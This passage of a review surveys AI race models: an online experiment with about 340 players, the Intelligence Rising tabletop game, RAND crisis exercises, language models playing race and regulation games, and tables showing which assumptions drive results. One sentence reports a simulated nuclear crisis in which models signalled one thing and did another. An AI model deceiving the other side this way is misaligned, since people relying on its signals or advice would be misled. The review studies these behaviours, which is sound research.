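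The providers also differ in their learning rate, which is 0.20 for aggressive or competitive ones and 0.10 for safety-oriented ones. The program averages each provider's last three chosen budgets so that one surprising test score does not disrupt its plans. Either fixed rules or language models can make the choices. These features represent a company more realistically than a single choice of speed does, but each one needs a numerical value, and data on how laboratories revise their safety budgets are scarce. The ceiling on capability also makes the simulation a poor fit for a takeoff, where progress speeds up as systems improve.

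RAND has modelled how a country's lead in AI can reinforce itself. Its second model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and their hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. The model varies how fast investment grows and how strongly a hardware shortage limits use. Gan's domestic race leaves out these feedbacks, so a laboratory's compute grows at the same rate regardless of how many customers it serves.

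## People as the players: experiments and tabletop games

The models so far assume that developers either work out their best choice or copy whoever earns more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also helped create the repeated race, had people make the decisions instead. Tabletop games also let players take actions that no modeller specified in advance.

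### The race that participants ran

About 340 people played in pairs over the internet, each playing a company competing for "technological supremacy". About 130 more signed up but did not finish, mostly because they ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

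The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

As in the theoretical race, a player's private risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds they had played unsafely. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. Only a winner, or players tied for first, could have a setback, so losers kept their small earnings however unsafely they had played.

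Players who never changed their behaviour would earn the following amounts on average.

| Player and rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the 10 percent group, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. In the other groups, two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones, and neither safe player gains by switching to unsafe development for the whole race.

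However, a player can do better by being unsafe only once. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe move wins the whole prize by half a step. It adds a risk of less than 7 percent in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group, so the player expects about 103 and 99 units respectively, instead of 59. Unconditional safety is easy to exploit in all three groups because, as in the theoretical race, a tiny lead takes the entire prize.

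### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. This protects against the common practice of running many analyses and reporting only the ones that happen to work.

The researchers expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight difference. Still, the higher risk had no visible effect on how people played, even though two players who were always unsafe would earn only a quarter as much in the 90 percent group as in the 60 percent group.

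They also expected people who like risk to play differently. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often the participant played unsafely, so the result doesn't support the idea that unsafe players are just those who enjoy gambling. It is weak evidence that attitudes to risk are irrelevant, because one choice among six gambles is a coarse measure.

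Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing that participants were not behaving as their first model predicted. Players in this group were unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference from both other groups in simple comparisons of players' averages. One of the paper's figure captions reverses the direction, but its table of averages is clear.

The paper's main regressions, which estimate the influence of several factors at once, do not find a significant difference between the risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that, after the first round, the history of the race matters more than the level of risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference is already insignificant in the regression that leaves history out. A more likely reason is that the regressions account for two players in the same race reacting to each other,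 whereas the simple comparisons treat all participants as independent.

The groups also played at different times, the 60 percent group in June and July 2024, the 90 percent group between August and October, and the 10 percent group between November 2024 and July 2025. In the sample used for the regressions, 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The regressions take nationality into account, but the groups may differ in other ways. The evidence that people took more risks when the danger was low is suggestive at best.

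### Reacting to the rival

After finding no support for either planned hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made from the second round onwards. These analyses were exploratory, so their results are better treated as hypotheses to test in a new experiment than as confirmed findings.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. For players who had just been safe themselves, the coefficient in the two most detailed regressions is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of being unsafe after a safe move by the rival, the chance would be 65 percent after an unsafe move.

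The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance gives a weaker result. It allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race, and the coefficient falls to 0.28, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. If there were no real effect, an effect at least this large would appear by luck about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.057), which is above the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from differences between pairs, and not from players responding to the last move.

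People often reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, so the pattern is believable. But a player's move and the rival's previous move both depend on earlier events in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficient as causal. A cleaner test would be to secretly replace the rival with a program that chose its moves at random.

The paper's title refers to another result, the effect of falling behind, for which the evidence is weaker. In the most detailed regression, the effect of position can depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table applies that regression's coefficients to a player who would have a 50 percent chance of acting unsafely if level with the rival.

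| Previous round | Chance of an unsafe choice if one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both were safe | 57% |
| Player was safe, rival unsafe | 52% |
| Player was unsafe, rival safe | 46% |
| Both were unsafe | 45% |

Falling behind is associated with more unsafe play mainly after a round in which both players were safe. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is that falling behind is associated with less unsafe play. The paper directly tests only the first row, with a p-value of 0.048. The p-value is 0.113 when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, and 0.064 in the planned form of regression. A simpler regression, which assumes position has the same effect in all situations, finds that players who are ahead are slightly more unsafe, but that result isn't significant either.

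The effect of position is hard to measure in this race because players who are ahead have usually got there by being unsafe more often. A habit of being unsafe then looks like an effect of being ahead. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of that confusion, which may be why the effect of falling behind becomes a little stronger. An experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

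Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. This association is significant in the simplest regression that includes the first move, but is just short of significance in the most detailed one.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because participants in all three groups faced a rival and raced for the same prize. Unsafe development also earned them more in each round, whether or not it helped them win, so some may have chosen it for the immediate income. To measure competitive pressure, the experimenters would have to change the prize or remove the rival while keeping the other payoffs the same.

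### A model fitted to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One is always safe and another is always unsafe. The third is the conditionally safe strategy from the theoretical race. The fourth, which they call "conditionally antisocial safe", also copies the rival's last move but starts unsafe rather than safe. They included it because many participants had opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. In the model, strategies spread through a population by imitation, using the same formula as in the theoretical race, and players occasionally switch to a random strategy.

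When imitation depends strongly on earnings (β = 2), the model predicts that players who are always unsafe will dominate if the maximum risk is below about 20 percent. Between 20 and 60 percent, players who start unsafe and then copy would dominate. Above 60 percent, conditionally safe players would dominate and unsafe choices would almost disappear.

The takeover at high risk depends on an odd rule that only players who finish first, alone or tied, can suffer a setback. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is also always unsafe ties for first place and expects about 7 units after allowing for a setback. A conditionally safe player falls half a step behind at the start and never catches up, so it avoids the setback and keeps about 17 units. This higher payoff lets conditionally safe players start to spread among unsafe ones. When they meet each other,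 they are safe throughout and earn 59 units. They would lose their advantage over unsafe players if losers could also suffer setbacks from their own unsafe choices, as a real company can when it skips precautions without being in the lead.

The participants' behaviour did not change sharply at any level of risk, so the strong version of the model fits it badly. The best fit has very weak imitation (β = 0.01) and a 5 percent chance of switching to a random strategy. At this β, a player would have a 62 percent chance of copying another who earned 50 units more, compared with 50 percent if earnings played no role.

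If earnings played no role, the model would produce unsafe choices half the time, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. The observed averages were 64, 56 and 56 percent, so the model only has to account for modest departures from 50 percent. A cruder rule, that people choose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time whatever the risk, would come within 6 percentage points of the observed average in every group.

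Fitting a model after the fact is weaker evidence than predicting a result. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing how people played, then tuned the strength of imitation to match the averages. A model this flexible can match three averages even if it is wrong about why people made their choices. The 10 percent group offers some support for the model, because an updated version predicted a clearer difference at low risk before that group played, and the average moved in the predicted direction. A stricter test would keep the fitted values fixed and predict behaviour at a risk of 30 percent, or under a rule that also exposes losers to setbacks. The race is easy to repeat with new players, and researchers have already had language models play one of the same type.

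In the model, players also copy successful players from other races. Participants in the experiment couldn't do this, because each ran one race and saw no earnings but their own and their rival's. None of the model's four strategies depends on who is ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the two conditional strategies as rough substitutes for a rule based on position in the race, which would have made the model harder to analyse.

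### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in 2018, gives its players far more freedom than the online experiment, whose participants could make only one kind of decision. Most sessions have eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

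In each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research and takes up to two "policy actions", which it describes in its own words. Because of this limit, teams have to prioritize. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out the combined results. Teams can also keep an action or their research secret from other teams.

The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which affect the success of its actions. Research follows a simplified technology tree with two branches, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, players can build "radically transformative AI", which the designers compare to the steam engine or the invention of farming.

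Applications of AI also create "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can use their actions to reduce. Each team has its own victory conditions, but some outcomes are a loss for everyone. The facilitator judges how safe a finished system is, whereas the models in earlier sections use an equation to set the danger. The facilitator also decides matters such as what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company.

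*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* collects the impressions of three facilitators from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. They report that races destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between teams and doubts about whether they will hold are recurring themes. Cybersecurity is often critical, and unexpected crises can change the direction of a game. Companies and their governments often want different things.

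In most games, the companies also made progress faster than the governments could regulate it. Government teams tended to respond to the last problem, and when they did try to plan ahead, they were usually too late.

### Where the patterns come from

The last of these patterns is partly built into the game. Its designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, because they believed that regulation of new technology usually arrives late. A game with this rule can't confirm that belief. It is more informative that most government teams failed to get ahead of the cycle of new technology and new harms, even though players went through it several times in a single game.

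The game also had only four teams, so it was almost bound to produce the finding that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI. The paper supports this finding with separate evidence about computing power and talent in the real industry.

The conclusion that races are destabilising depends on the facilitators' judgment as well as the rules. A facilitator who expects rushed AI to be dangerous is more likely to decide that a team's rushed system has gone wrong. The facilitators acknowledge that they decided questions of safety somewhat differently. All three also helped design the game, co-wrote the paper and regularly exchanged lessons over the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

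The study's reliance on memory is another weakness. Facilitators were supposed to record the main events of each game on a form afterward, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each facilitator reread the notes on their own games and separately listed what they had learned. A colleague who hadn't facilitated any of the games then helped them sort the lists into common themes. This makes it harder for one person to dominate the conclusions, but it can't recover events that nobody wrote down, and dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones.

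The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many members who work on AI risk. The facilitators think the players' expertise made their actions more realistic, which seems right for technical and policy details. But people who already believe that an AI race could end in disaster may be quicker to seek an agreement than a real minister or chief executive would be. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which could have the same effect on players.

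Because the core rules hardly changed over the period, the 43 games can't be used to tell which rule produced which pattern. The designers added a menu of possible AI policies in 2023, but the study leaves out the games that used it. The paper describes a type of policy game called "alternative conditions", in which organisers vary the setting and compare players' decisions. For example, half the groups might play with reliable inspections and half without. Intelligence Rising, however, was designed mainly for teaching.

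A teaching game can show modellers what they have left out. Most race models let developers choose only their speed or their precautions. In Intelligence Rising, players can also steal research, hide a project or take over a company, and cyber operations came up often enough for the facilitators to single them out. *Against racing to AGI* relied on theft and sabotage to argue that winning alone is worth less than it seems, so the frequency of such actions in play is a reason to include them in models. But how often an action or outcome occurred in the 43 games is not an estimate of how likely it is in reality.

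### Crisis exercises since 2025

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and give the players a narrower task. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. They discuss what it means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.

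RAND has published separate reports on individual scenarios under the shared title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover the Two Moonshots scenario, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario.

These exercises are set in a world with an AI race, but the players do not race each other. They all belong to the same government, and the crisis comes from a prepared scenario rather than an opposing team. Such an exercise can reveal what American officials might overlook or disagree about, but not whether a rival would answer restraint with restraint, which most of the race models try to work out. Testing that would require some participants to play the rival and have their own reasons to win.

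RAND's exercises have an advantage in numbers. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players in each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied the numbers for Gan's model, also has a tabletop exercise, and its *About Us* page invites other groups to run it.

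With so many sessions, organisers could run controlled comparisons. They could give every group the same crisis, tell a random half that the rival has offered to pause, and compare how many groups in each half recommend pausing or pressing ahead. A few dozen groups would be enough to detect a large effect, provided organisers decided beforehand what to count and published every result.

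## Language models as the players

Crisis exercises would be more informative with controlled comparisons, but those require many groups of busy people. Language models can replay the same race hundreds of times with one rule changed, and they can respond to moves that aren't in any payoff table. It is much less clear whether their choices are evidence about real developers.

### How a race runs

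In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models play the race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Suppose that after three rounds one player has been unsafe once and its rival twice, putting them at 3.5 and 4 steps. A program writes a prompt for each player with the round number, the maximum private risk, both positions and the last round's moves. It sends each prompt to the model, which returns a move. Once the program has both moves, it updates the positions and earnings and determines whether the race is over.

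The program keeps the score, so a model's arithmetic mistakes can't corrupt the record. If the program can't read a move in the model's answer, it substitutes one. The researchers then treat the whole race as contaminated, because the substitute affects every later round.

### Checking that the model can follow the race

To test comprehension, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 41 questions about the game. They varied the wording and collected 685 answers.

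| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff of one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could nearly always repeat the rules but usually couldn't apply them. It got most expected payoffs wrong, so it wasn't weighing the prize against the risk, even when its moves looked reasonable.

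The audit covers only this one small model, which is not among the seven whose play the paper compares with people's. Larger models would probably do much better, but the paper doesn't report the same test for them. The main comparison therefore doesn't follow the paper's own rule of checking comprehension before interpreting behaviour.

The researchers also gave Qwen a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and added risk for each combination of moves. Its unsafe rate rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap. The card didn't improve its average earnings, which were 42.8 without it and 42.2 with it.

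### The same game in different words

In another test, the researchers presented the game through eight stories and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Qwen never chose the unsafe option when the story was about technology, whatever the risk. In other stories, it chose the unsafe option up to about a third of the time. The evolutionary model of this race predicts unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk, but Qwen's rates showed no such drop.

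The effect of the stories also depended on which letter meant safe. When P did, six of the stories led to different play from a plain, abstract version of the game, by up to 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant safe. The researchers alternated the letters between repetitions instead of trying both in each one, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. Its moves were reactions to wording, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a risk that it could calculate.

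Larger models can be just as sensitive. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to be strategic and maximise its payoff, and wrote this instruction as ordinary prose, a list or a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Modellers can't tell in advance how sensitive a model will be, so they need to test each one.

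### Seven models and 340 people

The main comparison in *Humans Are More Diverse* uses seven newer models, each playing 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 percent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The 340 people, all participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, were unsafe 56 percent of the time.

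These averages combine races with very different risks. For five of the models, the paper gives unsafe rates over whole races at each level.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
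| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models were more careful when the risk was higher, while the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the level of risk. It was unsafe almost every time at a risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Its average unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60 percent.

The model's moves fit the payoffs for two players who behave identically, since two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones only when the risk is lowest. This is a sensible way to play against a copy of itself, but a laboratory's rivals may behave differently from it. Races between different models would be a better test because a safe player could then meet one that exploits it.

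People varied far more than any one model. At every level of risk, some people almost always played safe and others almost never did, while how often each model played safe mostly stayed within a narrow range. A computer search for similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven.

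Some of this difference comes from the design of the comparison. The human sample contains 340 individuals, whereas each model is a single system answering nearly the same prompts repeatedly. One person who played the race 60 times might be just as predictable. Pooling the seven models would also give a much more varied population, with unsafe rates from 17 to 83 percent.

A similar average doesn't make a language model a good stand-in for people either. GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent is almost the same as the human figure, but it responded to its rival differently. In a statistical model built to predict each next move, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, at 51 percent. The predictions for people and GPT-5.4-nano were only a little better than guessing, so their shares describe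 weak patterns. Still, a modeller who picked GPT-5.4-nano for its average would probably get the wrong answer about what people do after a rival cuts corners.

### More rivals and assigned characters

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played races with three, four and five players. Under the game's payoffs, each extra player should strengthen the incentive to play unsafe. For example, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent and three players, a player that is always unsafe while the others are always safe expects about 46 units, compared with 36 if it is always safe too. With five players, it expects 44 compared with 18.

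| Players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe rate | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more unsafe as the group grew. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, chance could hide a modest trend. Larger groups also had longer prompts and a different payoff table. The third player may not explain the difference between GPT-5.4-nano's 84 percent in three-player races and its 54 percent in two-player ones, because the researchers ran no matching two-player races.

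Describing a character in the prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence about the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, a model outside the main seven. In the human experiment, participants' measured taste for risk made almost no difference.

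The paper distinguishes between the two. The human measure describes a person before the race, while the sentence in the prompt works as an instruction. If a modeller tells the model to play a reckless chief executive and it makes reckless decisions, this shows only that the model follows instructions, not how reckless executives behave in a race.

The assigned character also changed the apparent effect of falling behind. With no assigned character, GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent when leading. With a risk-loving character, it acted unsafely 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent when leading. This is probably because players who often act unsafely tend to take the lead, which also complicated the human results.

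### Users, developers and regulators

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* has language models play the user-trust game of Alalawi and colleagues. In each game, three copies of the same model take the roles of user, developer and regulator, and choose without communicating. Some games used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used Mistral AI's Mistral Large.

When a user adopts a safe system, the user, developer and regulator each gain 4. The developer loses 0.5 by following the rules and 1.5 if caught breaking them. Enforcing the rules reduces the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5. In half of the settings, users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it is good, which the paper calls conditional trust. The table shows the most common outcomes when the game is played once, alongside the evolutionary prediction.

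| Setting | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can't see reputations | Users adopt, developers break the rules, regulators don't enforce them | Users mostly refuse, developers vary, regulators often enforce | Mostly full cooperation |
| Conditional trust, cheap enforcement | Full cooperation | Full cooperation | No cooperation |
| Conditional trust, costly enforcement | No cooperation | Full cooperation | No cooperation |

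Letting users see reputations therefore had opposite effects on the two models. The GPT-4o results support publishing regulators' records, but the Mistral Large results are a reason not to. GPT-4o also cooperated when enforcement was costly, even though a regulator that enforces the rules gets 4 − 5 = −1 when everything goes well and would get 0 by doing nothing. In several of these settings the models were more cooperative than theory predicts, although the paper's abstract describes them as more pessimistic.

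Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started cooperative and became less so, while the users it played remained wary. This brought GPT-4o's results closer to what theory predicts for a one-shot game. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

The researchers next gave one player at a time a personality, in games where trust was conditional, enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly, and unsafe systems harmed users. A user could be risk-averse or risk-taking, a developer aggressive or cooperative, and a regulator lenient or strict. GPT-4o had cooperated fully without personalities, but with them both models usually ended with no cooperation. That outcome is stable because no player gains by changing its move alone, but each player gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 3.5 or 4.

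The paper suggests that specifying personalities makes results more repeatable, since the two models now agreed. However, opposite personalities often led to the same outcome, so including any personality in the prompt may have mattered more than which one it was. If so, we can learn little from the agreement about cautious users or strict regulators.

A companion study, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), uses the same two models and adds commentators. They can investigate either developers or regulators, and they gain reputation when their advice to users is correct.

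### Laboratories played by their own models

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more ambitious design. In this open-source game, each model plays the company that made it: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek.

Each turn covers a year. A company can send short messages to the others and take up to two of seven actions, such as buying compute, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. A jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini checks that the proposed actions are allowed, and a program then carries them out together. The same three models also score how well each company behaved and how prosperous the world is, and they adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments.

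A company's final score is a weighted sum of its resources and its "alignment score" from the jury. The weights can decide who wins. Suppose one company has 80 points for resources and 40 for alignment, and another has 50 and 80. If resources count for 70 percent, the first company wins 68 to 59. If they count for 30 percent, the second wins 71 to 52. The players bought more compute when resources counted for more and showed more restraint when alignment did, so their restraint depended partly on the weights the game's designers chose.

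DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L call their work a proof of concept. They ran a few dozen three-year games across several scenarios and say they need more and longer runs before drawing firm conclusions. Claude's score improved the most relative to its starting point, and games in which the companies exchanged messages scored higher on prosperity. But Claude, GPT and Gemini also judged the games they played in, while DeepSeek's model only played. Rotating the companies among the models and using judges that don't play would show how much of Claude's improvement comes from the model rather than from its role or the judges.

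The game also omits the tradeoff between safety and speed, which is essential to a model of a dangerous race and which most of the earlier models assume. None of the seven actions is safety research, and the rules include no chance of a catastrophe. There is little reason to expect Claude to decide as Anthropic's executives would. Claude is trained to be a useful assistant, and a company's strategy also depends on its investors, its staff and what its leaders know privately.

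### From simulated players to executives

Unlike equations, language models can respond to a leaked memo, a proposed merger or a threat of nationalisation, as human players do in Intelligence Rising. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which models can carry out any stage of a written wargame, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its trial games was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. Organisers could run such a game a hundred times with reliable inspections and a hundred times without, then compare the results, which they can't do with Intelligence Rising's 43 sessions.

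Repeating races with the same prompt reduces only random error. A thousand independent races would estimate an unsafe rate of 50 percent to within about 3 percentage points, but only for that prompt. Another layout of the same instructions might give a completely different rate, as it did for GPT-5.2. A study of inspections would need to show that their effect holds when the wording, format and model change.

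Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims from a simulation need more testing. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest checks, such as trying another prompt and another model. One that claims to explain why something happens needs more, and one that recommends policies needs the most. By this standard, the race simulations so far are a source of hypotheses. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* goes too far when it uses results from two models that often disagreed to advise regulators to keep their costs manageable and improve detection.

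*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* handles this better. Its language models decide only strategic matters such as budgets, while fixed rules run the market and the scoring. The researchers base their statistical claims on many runs with rule-based players. They use a smaller number of runs with language models to check the direction of the results and read the players' stated reasons. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts anything.

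A harder problem is that the models' training data may include research on AI races. The theory has been public since 2013, and a model that recognises the game may repeat the published lesson that racing is dangerous. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* argues that its own game was too unusual to be in the training data. But it also suggests that the users played by GPT-4o were distrustful because the model had absorbed real attitudes to AI from that data, and it tests neither claim. One test would be to keep the description of a dangerous race but change the payoffs so that skipping precautions does no harm. A model that still played safe would be responding to the description rather than the payoffs. Claude Opus 5's choices changed sharply with the level of risk, which is some evidence that it, at least, uses the numbers.

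*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, also finds that researchers haven't adequately validated such simulations against real behaviour. It argues that language models may make validation harder because nobody can inspect the rule behind a decision. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes an older remedy, which is to require a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, because a wrong mechanism can easily match just one. GPT-5.4-nano would fail that test on the data from human players in the race, because it matches their average but not their response to rivals.

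Comparisons with professionals are rarer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found considerable but incomplete agreement. The experts are closer to real decision-makers than participants in an online experiment are, but they don't run AI companies, and a military crisis isn't a development race. None of these studies compares models' choices with those of AI executives, who would face the consequences of a bad decision for years.

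If companies or governments take strategic advice from language models, the models' choices matter whether or not they resemble a human leader's. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* raises the possibility that such advice could be used in drafting AI rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a nuclear crisis simulated by Payne (2026), in which leading models played opposing leaders and sometimes signalled one thing and did another. Sensitivity to wording matters for a government that uses such an adviser, because two officials who put the same question in different formats could get opposite advice.

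## Which assumptions decide the results

Researchers have studied the race using equations, human players and language models, but in each case a modeller wrote the rules. Changing the rules one at a time shows which conclusions depend on them. The short repeated race of Han and colleagues suits this because readers can recompute its payoffs by hand. In that race, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and the first to finish 100 rounds of work wins 10,000 units. The figures below are calculated from those payoffs, including the small income from product sales.

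| Rule | Mutual safety is the better outcome above a risk of | Safe development is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| Original: developers count income per round | 33% | 77% |
| Developers count income per race | 0% | 66% |
| A setback costs outsiders as much as it costs the developer | 17% | 77% |
| A setback costs outsiders nine times as much | 3% | 77% |
| The runner-up gets 30 percent of the prize | 33% | 55% |
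| The runner-up gets half of the prize | 33% | 33% |

### Income per round or per race

Before allowing for setbacks, two unsafe developers earn 76.5 units each per round and two safe ones earn 51 each. But the unsafe pair finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100, so each developer earns 5,100 over the whole race either way. If developers care about the total, any risk of a setback makes mutual safety the better outcome. The innovation zone, in which Han and colleagues advise against restraining unsafe development, then disappears, and the dilemma covers risks from 0 to about 66 percent.

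Income per round is a sensible measure for a company that can start another race of equal value as soon as it finishes one, which perhaps describes a maker of chatbots. But a company can win the race to transformative AI only once. It may still want the prize sooner, but ordinary impatience doesn't justify much risk. Suppose that 100 rounds take ten years and that developers discount future income at 5 percent a year. If product sales are left out, two unsafe developers then do better than two safe ones only if the risk is below 15 percent. The discount rate would have to be about 13 percent to raise that threshold to the original 33 percent.

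### Harm to outsiders

The original payoffs also leave out everyone except the developers. Suppose that each developer's setback costs outsiders D units for every round of the race. Mutual safety is then better for developers and outsiders together if

51 > 76.5(1 − p_r) − p_r·D, which simplifies to p_r > 25.5/(76.5 + D).

The threshold is 0.33 when D, the damage a setback does to outsiders, is 0. It falls to 0.17 when D is 76.5 and to 0.03 when D is 688.5, and it would be about 0.003 if a setback did a hundred times as much damage to outsiders as to the developer. Developers behave the same whatever the value of D, because none of them bears that damage, so unsafe development still spreads at any risk up to 77 percent.

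Outsiders may also gain from getting AI sooner. If their benefit from a working system equals the developers' whole income, the threshold at the highest of the three values of D rises from 3 to 6 percent, still far below 33 percent. So the advice to leave low-risk races alone depends mostly on how the modellers add up gains and losses, and it is weak for any system that could badly hurt people who had no part in building it.

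### Where the models disagree

The next table compares the main models. "Safer" and "riskier" show how the danger changes as a feature increases, and a dash means the model omits the feature or holds it fixed. The last two columns give each model's assumption and its effect.

| Model | More developers | A larger lead | More information | More resources | Who bears the loss | How players decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
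| Armstrong and colleagues | Mostly riskier | Safer | Riskier or safer | – | All teams: weak rivals give way | One best reply: a close rival adds risk |
| Abraham and colleagues | – | – | Safer if it exposes cheating | – | Both states: a bigger loss favours mutual restraint | Best reply: racing invites racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | – | Can tempt the weaker state to race | – | – | Both states: a bigger loss favours a pause | Best reply: luck favours a pause |
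| Han and colleagues | Riskier | Any lead wins everything: riskier | Exposure to customers: little effect in a short race | – | Risk-taker: only a high risk deters | Imitation: unsafe development spreads below 77% |
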